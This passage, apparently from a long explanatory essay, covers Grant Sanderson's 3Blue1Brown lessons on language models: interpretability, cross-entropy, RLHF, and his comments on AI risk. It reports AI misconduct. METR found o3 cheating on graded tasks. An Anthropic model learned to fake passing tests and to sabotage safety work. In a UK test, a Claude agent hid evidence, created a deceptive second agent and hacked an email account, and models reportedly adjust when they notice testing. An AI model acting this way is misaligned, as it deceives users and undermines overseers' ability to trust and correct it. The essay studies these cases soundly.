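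One of the larger autoencoders also revealed an example of memorisation. A series of features fired one after another on "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from software licences, each helping to predict the next part. It's surprising that a model with 512 neurons has room for something so specific, but superposition would explain it.

But the phrase "true features" is too strong. With a larger autoencoder, one feature for a kind of text tends to split into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features, and think there may be no right answer to how many there are. The method also takes a lot of computation. An autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters.

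Autoencoders may not help much with Sanderson's question of how a model stores facts, either. An autoencoder could show that a vector contains the features "Michael", "Jordan" and "basketball", but not how the weights get from the names to the sport. The DeepMind researchers hadn't tried autoencoders, but guessed for this reason that the method wouldn't have solved their problem.

### Where the research stands now

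Researchers have become more doubtful about sparse autoencoders since the video came out in August 2024. By July 2025 Nanda considered them overrated and had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models.

Some features aren't single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that need at least two dimensions, such as a circle on which the days of the week lie in order. They found these features with sparse autoencoders, so researchers can use the tool to help find its own limits. For Sanderson's purposes this is a fairly small correction, since many features still seem to be directions.

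Interference is a more serious obstacle. Some connections between features serve no purpose and exist only because the features overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central problem for understanding a model's circuits in general. Researchers can partly avoid it by tracing only the features that are active on one particular prompt, but this explains only how the model answered that prompt.

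Other researchers are returning to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons can be used to describe a model's computations about as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders. They then used neurons to trace circuits without training an autoencoder. This weakens the idea, which a viewer could easily take from the chapter, that neurons are the wrong place to look. It doesn't show that one neuron is dedicated to Michael Jordan, because a circuit can involve few neurons even if each of them also has other functions.

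Researchers can also study fact storage without taking a trained model apart. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) set the weights of an MLP directly so that it stores a chosen list of facts, with no retraining. Sanderson similarly chooses the weights by hand in chapter 7, though he stores only one fact. Their method shows that MLPs can store facts, but training may well arrive at a different method, and Dugan and colleagues say that the mechanisms in real language models are still unclear. Garcia and others continued the work in *MLPs Are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on building such blocks efficiently for transformers, which appears in the "compression" directory of the writer Gwern's website.

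### Why researchers want to find the features

Elhage and colleagues do this work because they want to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing can't provide this confidence, but a complete list of a model's features might, since researchers could then examine everything the model can represent, including dangers nobody had thought to test for.

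The researchers expect a model to have a feature for deception, since it needs one to understand novels or news reports. They hope to show that such features play no part in the circuits that decide what the model itself does. Superposition makes this harder because it makes features hard to list. If every neuron had one meaning, researchers could list the features by going through the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues also suggest a less ambitious approach, monitoring a model for particular safety-relevant features while it runs. This doesn't require a complete list of features, but it would miss any dangerous feature researchers hadn't found.

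The DeepMind researchers counted their failure to explain how the model looks up athletes' sports as evidence against fully reverse-engineering a model, but not as a disaster for safety. They think the computations that matter most for alignment probably happen in later layers, and that researchers can study how those layers use facts without knowing how earlier layers looked them up. That seems reasonable for athletes and their sports, but it is less reassuring if a dangerous behaviour also depends on something the model has memorised, such as a response to one specific phrase.

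Sanderson covers the technical part of this argument but not the reason for it. He says superposition may help to explain why language models are "especially hard to interpret", and presents this as a puzzle about high-dimensional space that he finds fascinating in its own right. Neither the video nor the written lesson mentions deception, safety or risk.

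## What the series says about training, and what it leaves out

Sanderson planned to cover training right after explaining how language models store facts. At the end of chapter 7, he and Sun write that the short answer to how a language model learns is that "it's all backpropagation". They leave the cost function for language models, RLHF and scaling laws for the next chapter. More than two years later, that chapter hasn't come out. Sanderson has since covered the cost function at length and RLHF in a few sentences, but none of his lessons has scaling laws in its title.

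### What came out instead

The few sentences are in the short introduction of November 2024, where Sanderson and Sun mostly describe pretraining and its scale. Reading GPT-3's training text day and night would take a person more than 2,600 years. At a billion additions and multiplications per second, training the largest models would take well over 100 million years, which works out to more than 3 × 10^24 operations.

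The videos call RLHF "just as important" as pretraining but describe it in three sentences. These sum up its purpose fairly, but a viewer could easily think that each worker's correction goes straight into the model. Standard RLHF instead uses a second network that learns to predict the workers' judgments, and a lot of what can go wrong with RLHF involves this network.

The 2026 videos began as the explanation of the cost function that the series was missing. On the website, the next-lesson link after chapter 7 now leads to the second of these videos, which covers cross-entropy. Sanderson writes that it starts with how cross-entropy arises in the study of compression, then covers a few applications to machine learning.

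### Entropy and cross-entropy

According to Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950*, the first 2026 video starts with a question from the 1940s about how far text can be compressed. The mathematician Claude Shannon found the answer, which depends on how predictable the text is.

Suppose a source sends the symbols A, B and C, and half of them are A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C. You could write each symbol with two binary digits, but writing A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11 uses fewer digits on average. The receiver can still tell where each symbol ends, because none of these codes is the beginning of another. The average length falls from 2 bits per symbol to ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

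In this code, a symbol with probability p gets −log₂ p bits, a number known as its surprisal. The average surprisal is the entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

Most probabilities aren't as convenient as ½ and ¼. *Coding Theory*, an online lesson, explains that even then no code can do better than the entropy, but a simple code can get within 1 bit per symbol of it, and more complicated codes can remove nearly all of that gap.

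Now suppose the code's designer had the wrong probabilities, q = (¼, ¼, ½), and so gave the shortest codeword to C. The symbols still occur with their true probabilities, p = (½, ¼, ¼).

| Symbol | True probability p | Code based on p | Assumed probability q | Code based on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 0 | ¼ | 10 |
| B | ¼ | 10 | ¼ | 11 |
| C | ¼ | 11 | ½ | 0 |
| Average cost | | 1.5 bits | | 1.75 bits |

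The cost of the mismatched code is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

The extra 0.25 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It can't be negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0. The KL divergence is minus the first sum (divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits), so it is at least 0, and it equals 0 only if q = p. Therefore, no code has a shorter average length than the one based on the true probabilities.

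Nobody knows the true probabilities for English. Shannon estimated its entropy at about one bit per character by having his wife, Betty, repeatedly guess the next letter of a book. Quanta Magazine gives 4.7 bits for letters chosen completely at random and 2.62 for letters in English words. The two figures for English differ because Shannon calculated 2.62 from the frequencies of whole words, whereas Betty could use all the preceding text. A better predictor gets a lower number, but no predictor can get below the entropy.

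### Why a model ends up matching its training text

A, B and C could be the words "mat", "sofa" and "floor" in a training text where the phrase "the cat sat on the" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "mat" 500 times and by each of the other two 250 times. The training program doesn't need these frequencies. For each occurrence, it adds −log q to the total, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The average over the 1,000 cases is exactly H(p, q), so the model gets the lowest loss, 1.5 bits, by predicting 50%, 25% and 25%.

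Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes the same rule for a whole text of T tokens. The loss is the sum of −log₂ q(xₜ | earlier tokens) over all the tokens, divided by T. (Programmers normally use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

The squared-error cost from the 2017 chapters would also be lowest at the true probabilities, but it would work less well for training. If the model gives the correct token a probability of only 0.001, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that token's score is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999, which pushes the score up strongly. With the squared error, the slope is at most about 0.004 in size because softmax is nearly flat there, so the model would hardly learn from its mistake.

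Minimising cross-entropy trains a model to match the text, whether or not the text is true. If three quarters of the pages that ask some question go on to repeat a popular misconception, the model with the lowest loss gives the misconception a probability of 75%. That prediction is correct for the pretraining task, but a user who asks the question wants a true answer.

Scaling laws, the third topic Sanderson promised, describe how the loss falls as developers make models bigger. A common formula for the loss is L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to many training runs. Increasing N and D shrinks the last two terms but leaves E, an estimate of the text's entropy. In the example, E is the 1.5 bits, and the rest of the loss is what a better model can avoid. Developers can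 use the formula to predict a model's loss before they train it, but they can't tell from the predicted loss how the model will behave.

### What "compression is intelligence" means

The title of the 2026 trilogy combines a theorem with a much more debatable idea. The theorem is that prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, as Sanderson explains in the first part. You can turn any model that predicts text into a program that compresses it, with a method known as arithmetic coding:

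1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
2. Keep the piece that belongs to the actual first token, divide that piece in the same way for the second token, and continue to the end of the text.
3. Send a binary number that identifies the final piece.

With the probabilities above, the text "ABA" leads to a piece of width ½ × ¼ × ½ = 1/16, which takes about 4 bits to identify. The total surprisal of the three symbols is also 4 bits. As Greene notes, arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum even for long texts. Training a model to predict better therefore also trains it to compress better. But the receiver needs the same model to decode the text, and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would be impractical for sending a single book.

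It is debatable whether compressing well amounts to being intelligent. One argument for it is that the easy ways to save space run out quickly. A program can save a lot by learning that "q" comes before "u", but to guess the murderer at the end of a mystery novel, it has to do something like follow the plot. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay on Princeton's AI blog, makes a different argument, that people understand new problems by relating them to old ones and forgetting the details. But that is lossy compression, which throws information away, while the theorem is about recovering every character.

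Even if the slogan is right, we can't infer from it what a system will use its intelligence for. A model that compresses fiction well has to predict a con artist's lines as accurately as a doctor's. Developers who want an assistant that behaves like the doctor need some other kind of training.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers could have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them, and they usually do this first. But people can often recognise a good result that they couldn't produce themselves. In *Large Language Models and RL from Human Feedback*, slides for a University of Utah course, Brown gives this as a reason to learn from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed this with a simulated robot in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip,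 and after about 900 choices the robot could do one. The paper came out a few months before Sanderson's first neural network video.

For a language model, workers compare two or more answers to the same prompt. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid from the first 2017 video. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the worker prefers the first answer is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is again the cross-entropy, which is −ln 0.731 = 0.31 if the worker preferred the first answer and −ln 0.269 = 1.31 if the worker preferred the second. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 0 has no special meaning.

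In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model to raise the scores. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(answer) − β × ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and its average is a KL divergence, as in the compression example. The developers choose β. Without the penalty, the model could end up writing strange text that happens to get a high score, since the reward model has only learned from the kinds of answers that workers compared.

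Sanderson and Sun's "all backpropagation" is still roughly true here. But the model picks tokens at random, and the program can't calculate a slope through a random pick. There is also no correct next token to train the model on. So the program generates several answers, compares their scores, and uses backpropagation to make the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

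Training with human feedback works very well, judged by which answers people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

### How a model can score well and answer badly

Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and the model can give only three answers: one that is correct but plain, one that is useless, and one that is wrong but looks excellent, with confident wording and tidy formatting. The workers who compared such answers didn't have time to run the code. They preferred the wrong answer to the correct one 73% of the time, so the reward model gives the wrong answer a score of 3 and the correct one a score of 2. The useless answer gets 0. The value to the user is 1 for the correct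 answer, 0 for the useless one and −1 for the wrong one, because it leads the user to fix something that isn't broken.

If training fully maximises the quantity above, the new probability of each answer is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). This is another softmax, with β as the temperature. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

| Penalty β | Correct | Useless | Wrong but impressive | Average reward | Average real value |
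|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 48% | 2% | 1.06 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 80.7% | 10.5% | 8.8% | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 76.2% | 1.3% | 22.5% | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 2.86 | −0.71 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table. The real value rises at first, as the useless answers disappear, and then falls until users would be better off with the untrained model. A developer who looks only at the reward sees steady improvement.

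The mistake here is in the workers' judgments. The reward model predicts their preferences perfectly, and the training finds the best solution to the problem it was given. In practice the reward model also makes mistakes, especially on answers unlike any it has learned from, and the penalty is probably more useful against those mistakes. But the penalty measures only the distance from the original model, so it limits improvements as well as tricks, and the developers have to choose β without seeing the last column.

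Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. This was already happening in the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, where a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

All of this uses mathematics that Sanderson has already taught: the sigmoid, softmax, cross-entropy and gradient descent. He could therefore introduce a central problem in alignment in a chapter on RLHF without speculating about the future. Some teachers cover training and alignment close together. The autumn 2026 schedule of Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* has a lecture on 17 September about how developers train modern language models, and one three weeks later on grading and reward hacking.

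### Reward hacking in real models

Developers now also train models with automatic graders, for example by rewarding code that passes tests. Confident wording doesn't affect whether code passes, but a model may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave models programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring and checked how they had earned their scores. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of tasks and 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at another. The models could generally see how the scoring worked in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program but wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program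 had already worked out.

o3 doesn't seem to have misunderstood what the user wanted. When the researchers asked it whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, so describing the task better might not be enough to stop it. METR studied the finished model and not its training, so the experiment doesn't show how o3 came to behave like this.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the training itself in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the tests appear to pass. As they expected, the model learned to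 cheat.

The model also began to misbehave in ways researchers hadn't trained it to. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

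The researchers taught the model the tricks in advance and chose tasks where the tricks worked, so the experiment can't show how often this happens by accident. It does show that a flaw in the grading can affect more than the graded task. While the worst result in the table above was a bad answer about a crashing program, the model rewarded here for faking test results also became less trustworthy elsewhere.

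### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, gave three public lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

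Christiano and Hinton connected the warning to how developers train models. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that they called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping people. Hinton said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". The last two columns of the table show the same difference.

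Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. A Claude agent that had been given a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and encountered the project's maintainers. It hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable, and hacked a maintainer's email. The agent went to great lengths to complete a task by means that nobody wanted. But this is a single case, and Field's account doesn't establish that reward hacking in training caused the behavior.

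Testing may also miss some of this behaviour. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Tests are then open to the same problem as the workers' comparisons, because a model can do well by giving evaluators what they want to see.

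In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a few days later, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. These numbers are one expert's judgments, and experiments on reward hacking can't produce them. The experiments support one step of his argument, that training on a score can teach a model something other than what its developers wanted. They don't establish the further steps that a takeover would require.

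According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. In the example with the crashing program, a worker with more time could have run the code, but more time may not help once the systems are much more capable than the people who grade them.

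## What the videos and Sanderson say about AI danger

The written versions of chapters 1, 5, 6 and 7 contain nothing like Christiano's warning. Some AI safety terms appear in them, but nearly always with a different meaning. Sanderson has come closer to the subject in interviews, though he has talked far more in them about mathematics and jobs than about danger.

### A word search through the lessons

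None of the four lessons uses the words "danger", "harm" or "safety". "Risk" occurs twice, both times in chapter 5. Sanderson and Sun write that models as large as GPT-3 risk being impossible to train, or overfitting, which means fitting the training data so closely that they do badly on new data. They also mention the risk of getting lost in all the numbers. (A search for the letters finds one more case in chapter 1, inside "asterisk".)

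"Alignment" occurs three times in chapter 6, where Sanderson uses it to describe a query and a key that point in similar directions. In chapters 1 and 7, "bias" means a parameter, except in one remark that the angles between random vectors have a bias towards 90 degrees. None of the lessons uses "bias" to mean prejudice.

The obvious place to discuss prejudice is Chapter 5, where Sanderson and Sun subtract "man" from "woman" and suggest that the model has a direction for gender because it is useful. A model needs such a direction to tell a king from a queen, but it becomes a prejudice if the words for some occupations lean towards "woman" and others towards "man" for no good reason. A viewer could check for this by adapting the lesson's test for plurals and taking the dot product of woman − man with the words for various jobs. Sanderson and Sun don't suggest this, and their next example uses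 Hitler and Mussolini.

The table compares the lessons with the four claims about AI that are easy to confuse. It also covers the short introduction of November 2024.

| Lesson | Models are hard to explain | Behaviour needs further training | Social harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | In part | No | No | No |
| Chapter 5 | In part | In the video only | No | No |
| Chapter 6 | Yes | No | No | No |
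| Chapter 7 | Yes | Promised for the next chapter | No | No |
| Short introduction | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The videos come closest to mentioning social harm in the short introduction, which uses the word "problematic" for some of the predictions that workers flag.

Sanderson's interest in opacity goes back to the beginning of the series. In 3Blue1Brown's first lesson, he says that looking inside a network makes it easier to repair. He adds that it is also useful when the network works, "but not for the reasons you might expect", because it can challenge your assumptions and reveal other ways to solve the problem. His point is close to a safety argument that he doesn't make there, which is that a system that passes its tests for the wrong reasons may fail when conditions change, much as the digit network confidently read random noise as a 5.

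At the end of the lesson, Sanderson finds it "kind of reassuring" that the network looks complicated, since a simpler one would have little hope of recognising digits. That makes sense if you're wondering how multiplications could read handwriting, but the same complexity makes it harder to be sure what a system will do.

In chapter 6, Sanderson writes that the weights do whatever the model needs to "best accomplish its goal of predicting the next token". This is a fair description of pretraining if "goal" means what the training rewards. People who worry about loss of control ask whether a trained model also has aims that it pursues in other situations. A viewer who took the sentence literally might think he had answered that question.

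In chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun call it "exceedingly challenging" to interpret what an MLP block is computing. Viewers of the 2024 chapters hear repeatedly that nobody fully understands these models, but they don't hear whether that matters outside the laboratory.

### GPT-3 and zombies in 2020

The podcaster Lex Fridman has published two interviews with Grant Sanderson. Fridman opened the first by asking whether aliens would have the same mathematics as humans, and the two went on to discuss notation and physics. In the second, in 2020, Fridman asked what Sanderson thought of GPT-3, which had just come out.

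Someone emailed Sanderson about using GPT-3 with manim to turn a description into a finished animation. "Like trying to put me out of a job here," he joked. He said he would be surprised if it worked as described, but he could imagine a partnership in which the model produces lots of ideas and a person refines them.

Sanderson's favourite demonstration came from Tim Blais, who runs the channel A Capella Science. GPT-3 had been trained on text written before Covid. Blais gave it a short description of a new virus spreading from Wuhan and had it continue the story month by month. The story started out surprisingly close to what had really happened and ended in a zombie apocalypse. Sanderson thought this was to be expected from a model trained on the internet, where stories that begin this way often end with zombies. He joked that, given the kind of year 2020 had been, he wouldn't be surprised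 if it was "onto something".

Sanderson declined to say much about how GPT-3 worked inside because he hadn't looked into it enough to "speak intelligently" about it. Less than four years later, he was explaining its matrices one by one. He was more willing to talk about whether such a program could do mathematics. As you add points to a circle and connect them all with straight lines, the number of regions goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31. A program that only recognises patterns will give 32 for the last number. An experienced mathematician will notice that nothing in the problem suggests doubling, and will test the pattern before trusting it. Sanderson said he would be surprised to see an algorithm do this, but he also said, "I think we'll get there on algorithms doing math like that."

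### No sharp line before AGI

In the October 2023 interview *Grant Sanderson (@3blue1brown)*, Patel asked whether an AI would have to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AGI usually means an AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds.

Sanderson said he had "no idea what people mean when they use the word AGI" and would expect ten people to give ten slightly different definitions. He thought they were looking for a sudden change that doesn't exist. GPT-4 already seemed general to him, in the sense that one training method had produced a model for a very wide range of tasks. He said it was also better at mathematics than most people, though not the best. A gold medal would mean that AI had caught up with the best in one more field.

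Patel suggested that an AI this creative would also threaten the jobs of podcasters and animators. Sanderson disagreed. He expected to be very impressed, but he thought other limits kept AI from replacing workers, such as its short memory and its difficulty in building relationships and understanding someone's point of view. He predicted a historic moment like AI's victories at chess and Go rather than something like the Industrial Revolution.

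The medal came less than two years later. Avigad (2026), a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in the slides *The Future of Mathematics* that Google DeepMind's systems reached silver level in 2024. Litt (2026) writes in *A beginning for mathematics* that models at OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold level the next year. Patel interviewed Sanderson again in 2026 and told him that his earlier answer had been "very wise and correct".

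It was correct about the medal, which didn't transform the economy. The comparison with chess has held up less well. A chess program can only play chess, whereas Litt writes that AI systems were resolving major open questions in mathematics on their own only about a year after the gold medals. Sanderson's main point, that progress is gradual, doesn't show whether AI is safe, because abilities can increase gradually and still reach a level at which people can't control the system. He used the point to question a label and drew no conclusion about danger from it.

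### The joke about doomers

Sanderson comes closest to commenting on catastrophe in *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel asked what he would be doing last as AI took over more of mathematics. Sanderson said he would probably be doing something like his current job until he dies. "If the doomers are right, maybe it'll be for the same reason," Patel replied, meaning that everyone might die soon.

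"Yeah," said Sanderson, and told an old joke that Terry Pratchett readers will recognise. If you build someone a fire, he's warm for a night, but if you set him on fire, he's warm for the rest of his life. Sanderson said that was where he was with AI, and went straight on to what teachers do besides explaining things.

This could be gloomy agreement or a polite way to change the subject. Sanderson didn't say whether the doomers have a good argument or how likely he thinks they are to be right, and Patel didn't ask. A search of Sanderson's lessons, interviews and posts found no estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and no position on whether AI could escape human control.

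Later in the same interview he talks about careers over the next fifty years. This doesn't show that he thinks disaster is unlikely. Career advice is useful only if careers still exist, so someone who thought disaster quite likely could give the same advice.

### A wrong proof that looks right

In the interview, Sanderson mentioned a "biggest fear" when answering a question about whether people would learn anything from an AI's proof of a famous conjecture. Out of context, the phrase could be mistaken for a statement about AI risk.

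His example was the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. The Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki presented a proof based on a large theory of his own. Other mathematicians needed a long time to understand the proof, and Sanderson thinks it is probably wrong. He fears that an AI will do the same, building a strange new theory that looks right and that mathematicians would spend years learning before they found the mistake.

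The fear here is of losing years of work, not of catastrophe, but the problem is similar to one that alignment researchers worry about. An AI produces something impressive, and the people who have to judge it can't easily tell whether it is correct. The workers in the example with the crashing program had this problem with an answer they could have checked in minutes.

Even a small error rate in AI-written proofs would be a nuisance. Sanderson imagines AI mathematicians that publish ten papers a day. If 99 out of 100 papers were right, you still wouldn't know whether a given paper was worth your time, because finding a mistake in a proof takes so much work.

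In mathematics, a good solution is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Readers then know the argument is correct before they try to understand it. Sanderson says "every other field would kill for that", and he is probably right. No program can give a similar guarantee for medical advice or a business plan. Even in mathematics, the check only covers the statement written in Lean, so people still have to make sure it is the one they meant.

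The computer check also makes Sanderson comfortable with leaving an AI alone for a long time. He suggests that an AI could keep adding to its own copy of Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, inventing definitions and conjectures as it goes. People could "look away for ten years" and then come back to see what it has found. He would probably want a second model to supervise it and keep it from pursuing useless theorems.

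Safety researchers would want to know other things before they left a capable system running for ten years, such as whether it could reach anything outside the library. Sanderson compares the system to a program playing Go against itself, off in a universe of its own. His lack of concern seems reasonable for a program confined like that, but it is little evidence of what he would think of an AI agent with internet access.

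At another point he imagines automated engineers building rockets that take people to the stars, although nobody knows how the rockets work. This bothers him because many people would still want to understand them. He treats understanding as valuable in itself. A safety researcher would add that people also need it to judge whether the rockets are safe.

### Flattery, false credit and bad judges

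Sanderson also has some complaints about the chatbots he uses. When he was trying to learn about something like semiconductors, he asked Claude for a well-illustrated video, and its top suggestion was supposedly by 3Blue1Brown. "I can guarantee that there's not," he remembers thinking. The video existed, but someone else had made it. (It was good, and he learned more from it than he would have by asking further questions.)

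Sanderson finds chatbots "a little too placating" as teachers. A good teacher will sometimes tell a student that they are asking the wrong question, but a chatbot praises the question and answers it, which he calls sycophantic. Researchers use the same word for a known side effect of training on human approval, but he doesn't discuss what causes the behaviour.

He and Patel then nearly describe the central problem with RLHF. Patel wonders why models still write badly, and Sanderson wonders why developers can't use a second model to grade the writing. He suspects that a model can tell an A essay from a B essay but not from one that somebody would want to read, and may even prefer the less insightful one. Patel agrees that essays with all the expected features mislead models, and calls this reward hacking.

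A grader makes the same mistake when it gives the highest reward to a wrong but impressive answer. The two men use the mistake to explain dull prose, and neither asks what happens when such a grader trains a system for more important tasks. Sanderson evidently understands how a flawed grader can teach a model the wrong behavior, and he could use this example in his promised chapter on RLHF if he makes it.

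### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mean

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is the conjecture that the interesting zeros of a certain function all lie on one straight line, and it has important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In June 2026, Patel asked whether an AI could solve a problem this difficult and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. Sanderson thought the answer would depend on the proof, and he could imagine three kinds.

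An AI might connect two fields that people had studied separately. Sanderson tells the story of the number theorist Hugh Montgomery, who found a formula for the spacing of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognised it at once, because the same formula describes certain random matrices that physicists use to study the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A language model knows both subjects, so it could notice such a link without a chance meeting. But office work rarely depends on surprising links between fields, so a proof like this wouldn't tell you much about jobs.

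Or the AI might have to build a new theory. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians could prove it only after they had developed two large bodies of theory and connected them. Sanderson would be surprised if an AI that could create the right theory for a problem didn't also affect the rest of the economy.

It might also just do more work than anyone else and produce a thousand pages of correct reasoning that teach nobody anything, in which case people would want a shorter version.

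AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, five months after the interview, so Sanderson's question about what such a proof would mean is no longer hypothetical. He applied his reasoning only to jobs, but it also applies to risk. An AI would need broad abilities to get around the people overseeing it, and by his argument a new theory would be better evidence of them than a clever connection or a very long calculation.

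Sanderson was already preparing a series about AI and mathematics when he spoke to Patel. His team had been interviewing mathematicians for more than a year and had heard their tone change between the middle of 2025 and 2026. The first episode was going to be about the Olympiad, particularly a problem that the AI, many strong students and the mathematician Terence Tao all got wrong. The correct answer is much simpler than an elegant one that seems right. Sanderson thinks ordinary people might do better on the problem because they don't expect an Olympiad problem to need a clever solution.

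### Jobs after AGI

The only social effect of AI that Sanderson discusses at length is on jobs. He used to think that once AI could prove theorems, mathematicians would move into his line of work, explaining the results. He now expects AI to be better at explaining than most people.

Sanderson thinks people will still want someone they trust to tell them which ideas are worth their time, like the curator of an art museum. He also calls teaching "one of the most stable post-AGI jobs that there is", since much of a teacher's work is coaching and motivating. He expects wealthy parents to spend their money on good teachers. In 2023 he didn't know what people meant by AGI, and though he now uses the term, he still doesn't define it.

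This is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it beyond comparisons such as one with musicians, whom he expects people to value even if AI makes better recordings. It also depends on parents having the money. If AI made a few companies very rich and put many parents out of work, schools could be in trouble however much children liked their teachers.

Sanderson is cautious about all this. When Patel asked what he would tell students who wonder whether to go into mathematics, he began, "I wouldn't trust any advice that I give." He pointed out that he is a YouTuber and doesn't work in the institutions these students want to join. His advice, to find out who pays for a job and why, would have been the same without AI. He also declined to predict that progress in mathematics will bring benefits elsewhere, though he would be a little disappointed if it hadn't within five years.

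Sanderson had doubts about recruiting mathematicians even before AI was good at mathematics. In the 2023 interview, he told Patel that students often tell him after talks that he is the reason they are going to graduate school. He was glad if more people liked mathematics, but he wasn't sure more of them should do doctorates in it, because he thought academic mathematics, finance and computer science almost certainly already had more than their share of talented people.

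By October 2026 he sounded more encouraging, at least in the title of that month's 3Blue1Brown video on the future of mathematics, "There's never been a better time to go into math". The following month, Avigad wrote in his slides that "everyone is anxious", students and young researchers most of all, and that the popular media present AI as an existential threat to the profession.

Avigad is optimistic too, but he brings safety into his argument. He thinks people will need mathematics to use AI safely, make sure its results are aligned with their goals, and keep control of their own decisions.

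## Who watches the series and how universities use it

Sanderson says more about the effects of AI in his interviews than in his lessons, but teachers assign the lessons. Some of those teachers run courses on AI safety.

### Views of the channel and its chapters

On 19 June 2025 the channel had 7.38 million subscribers and about 660 million views, according to the YouTube analytics company vidIQ. The Wikipedia article *3Blue1Brown* gave 8.15 million and 725 million for 5 March 2026, and the totals have since passed 8.8 million and 800 million.

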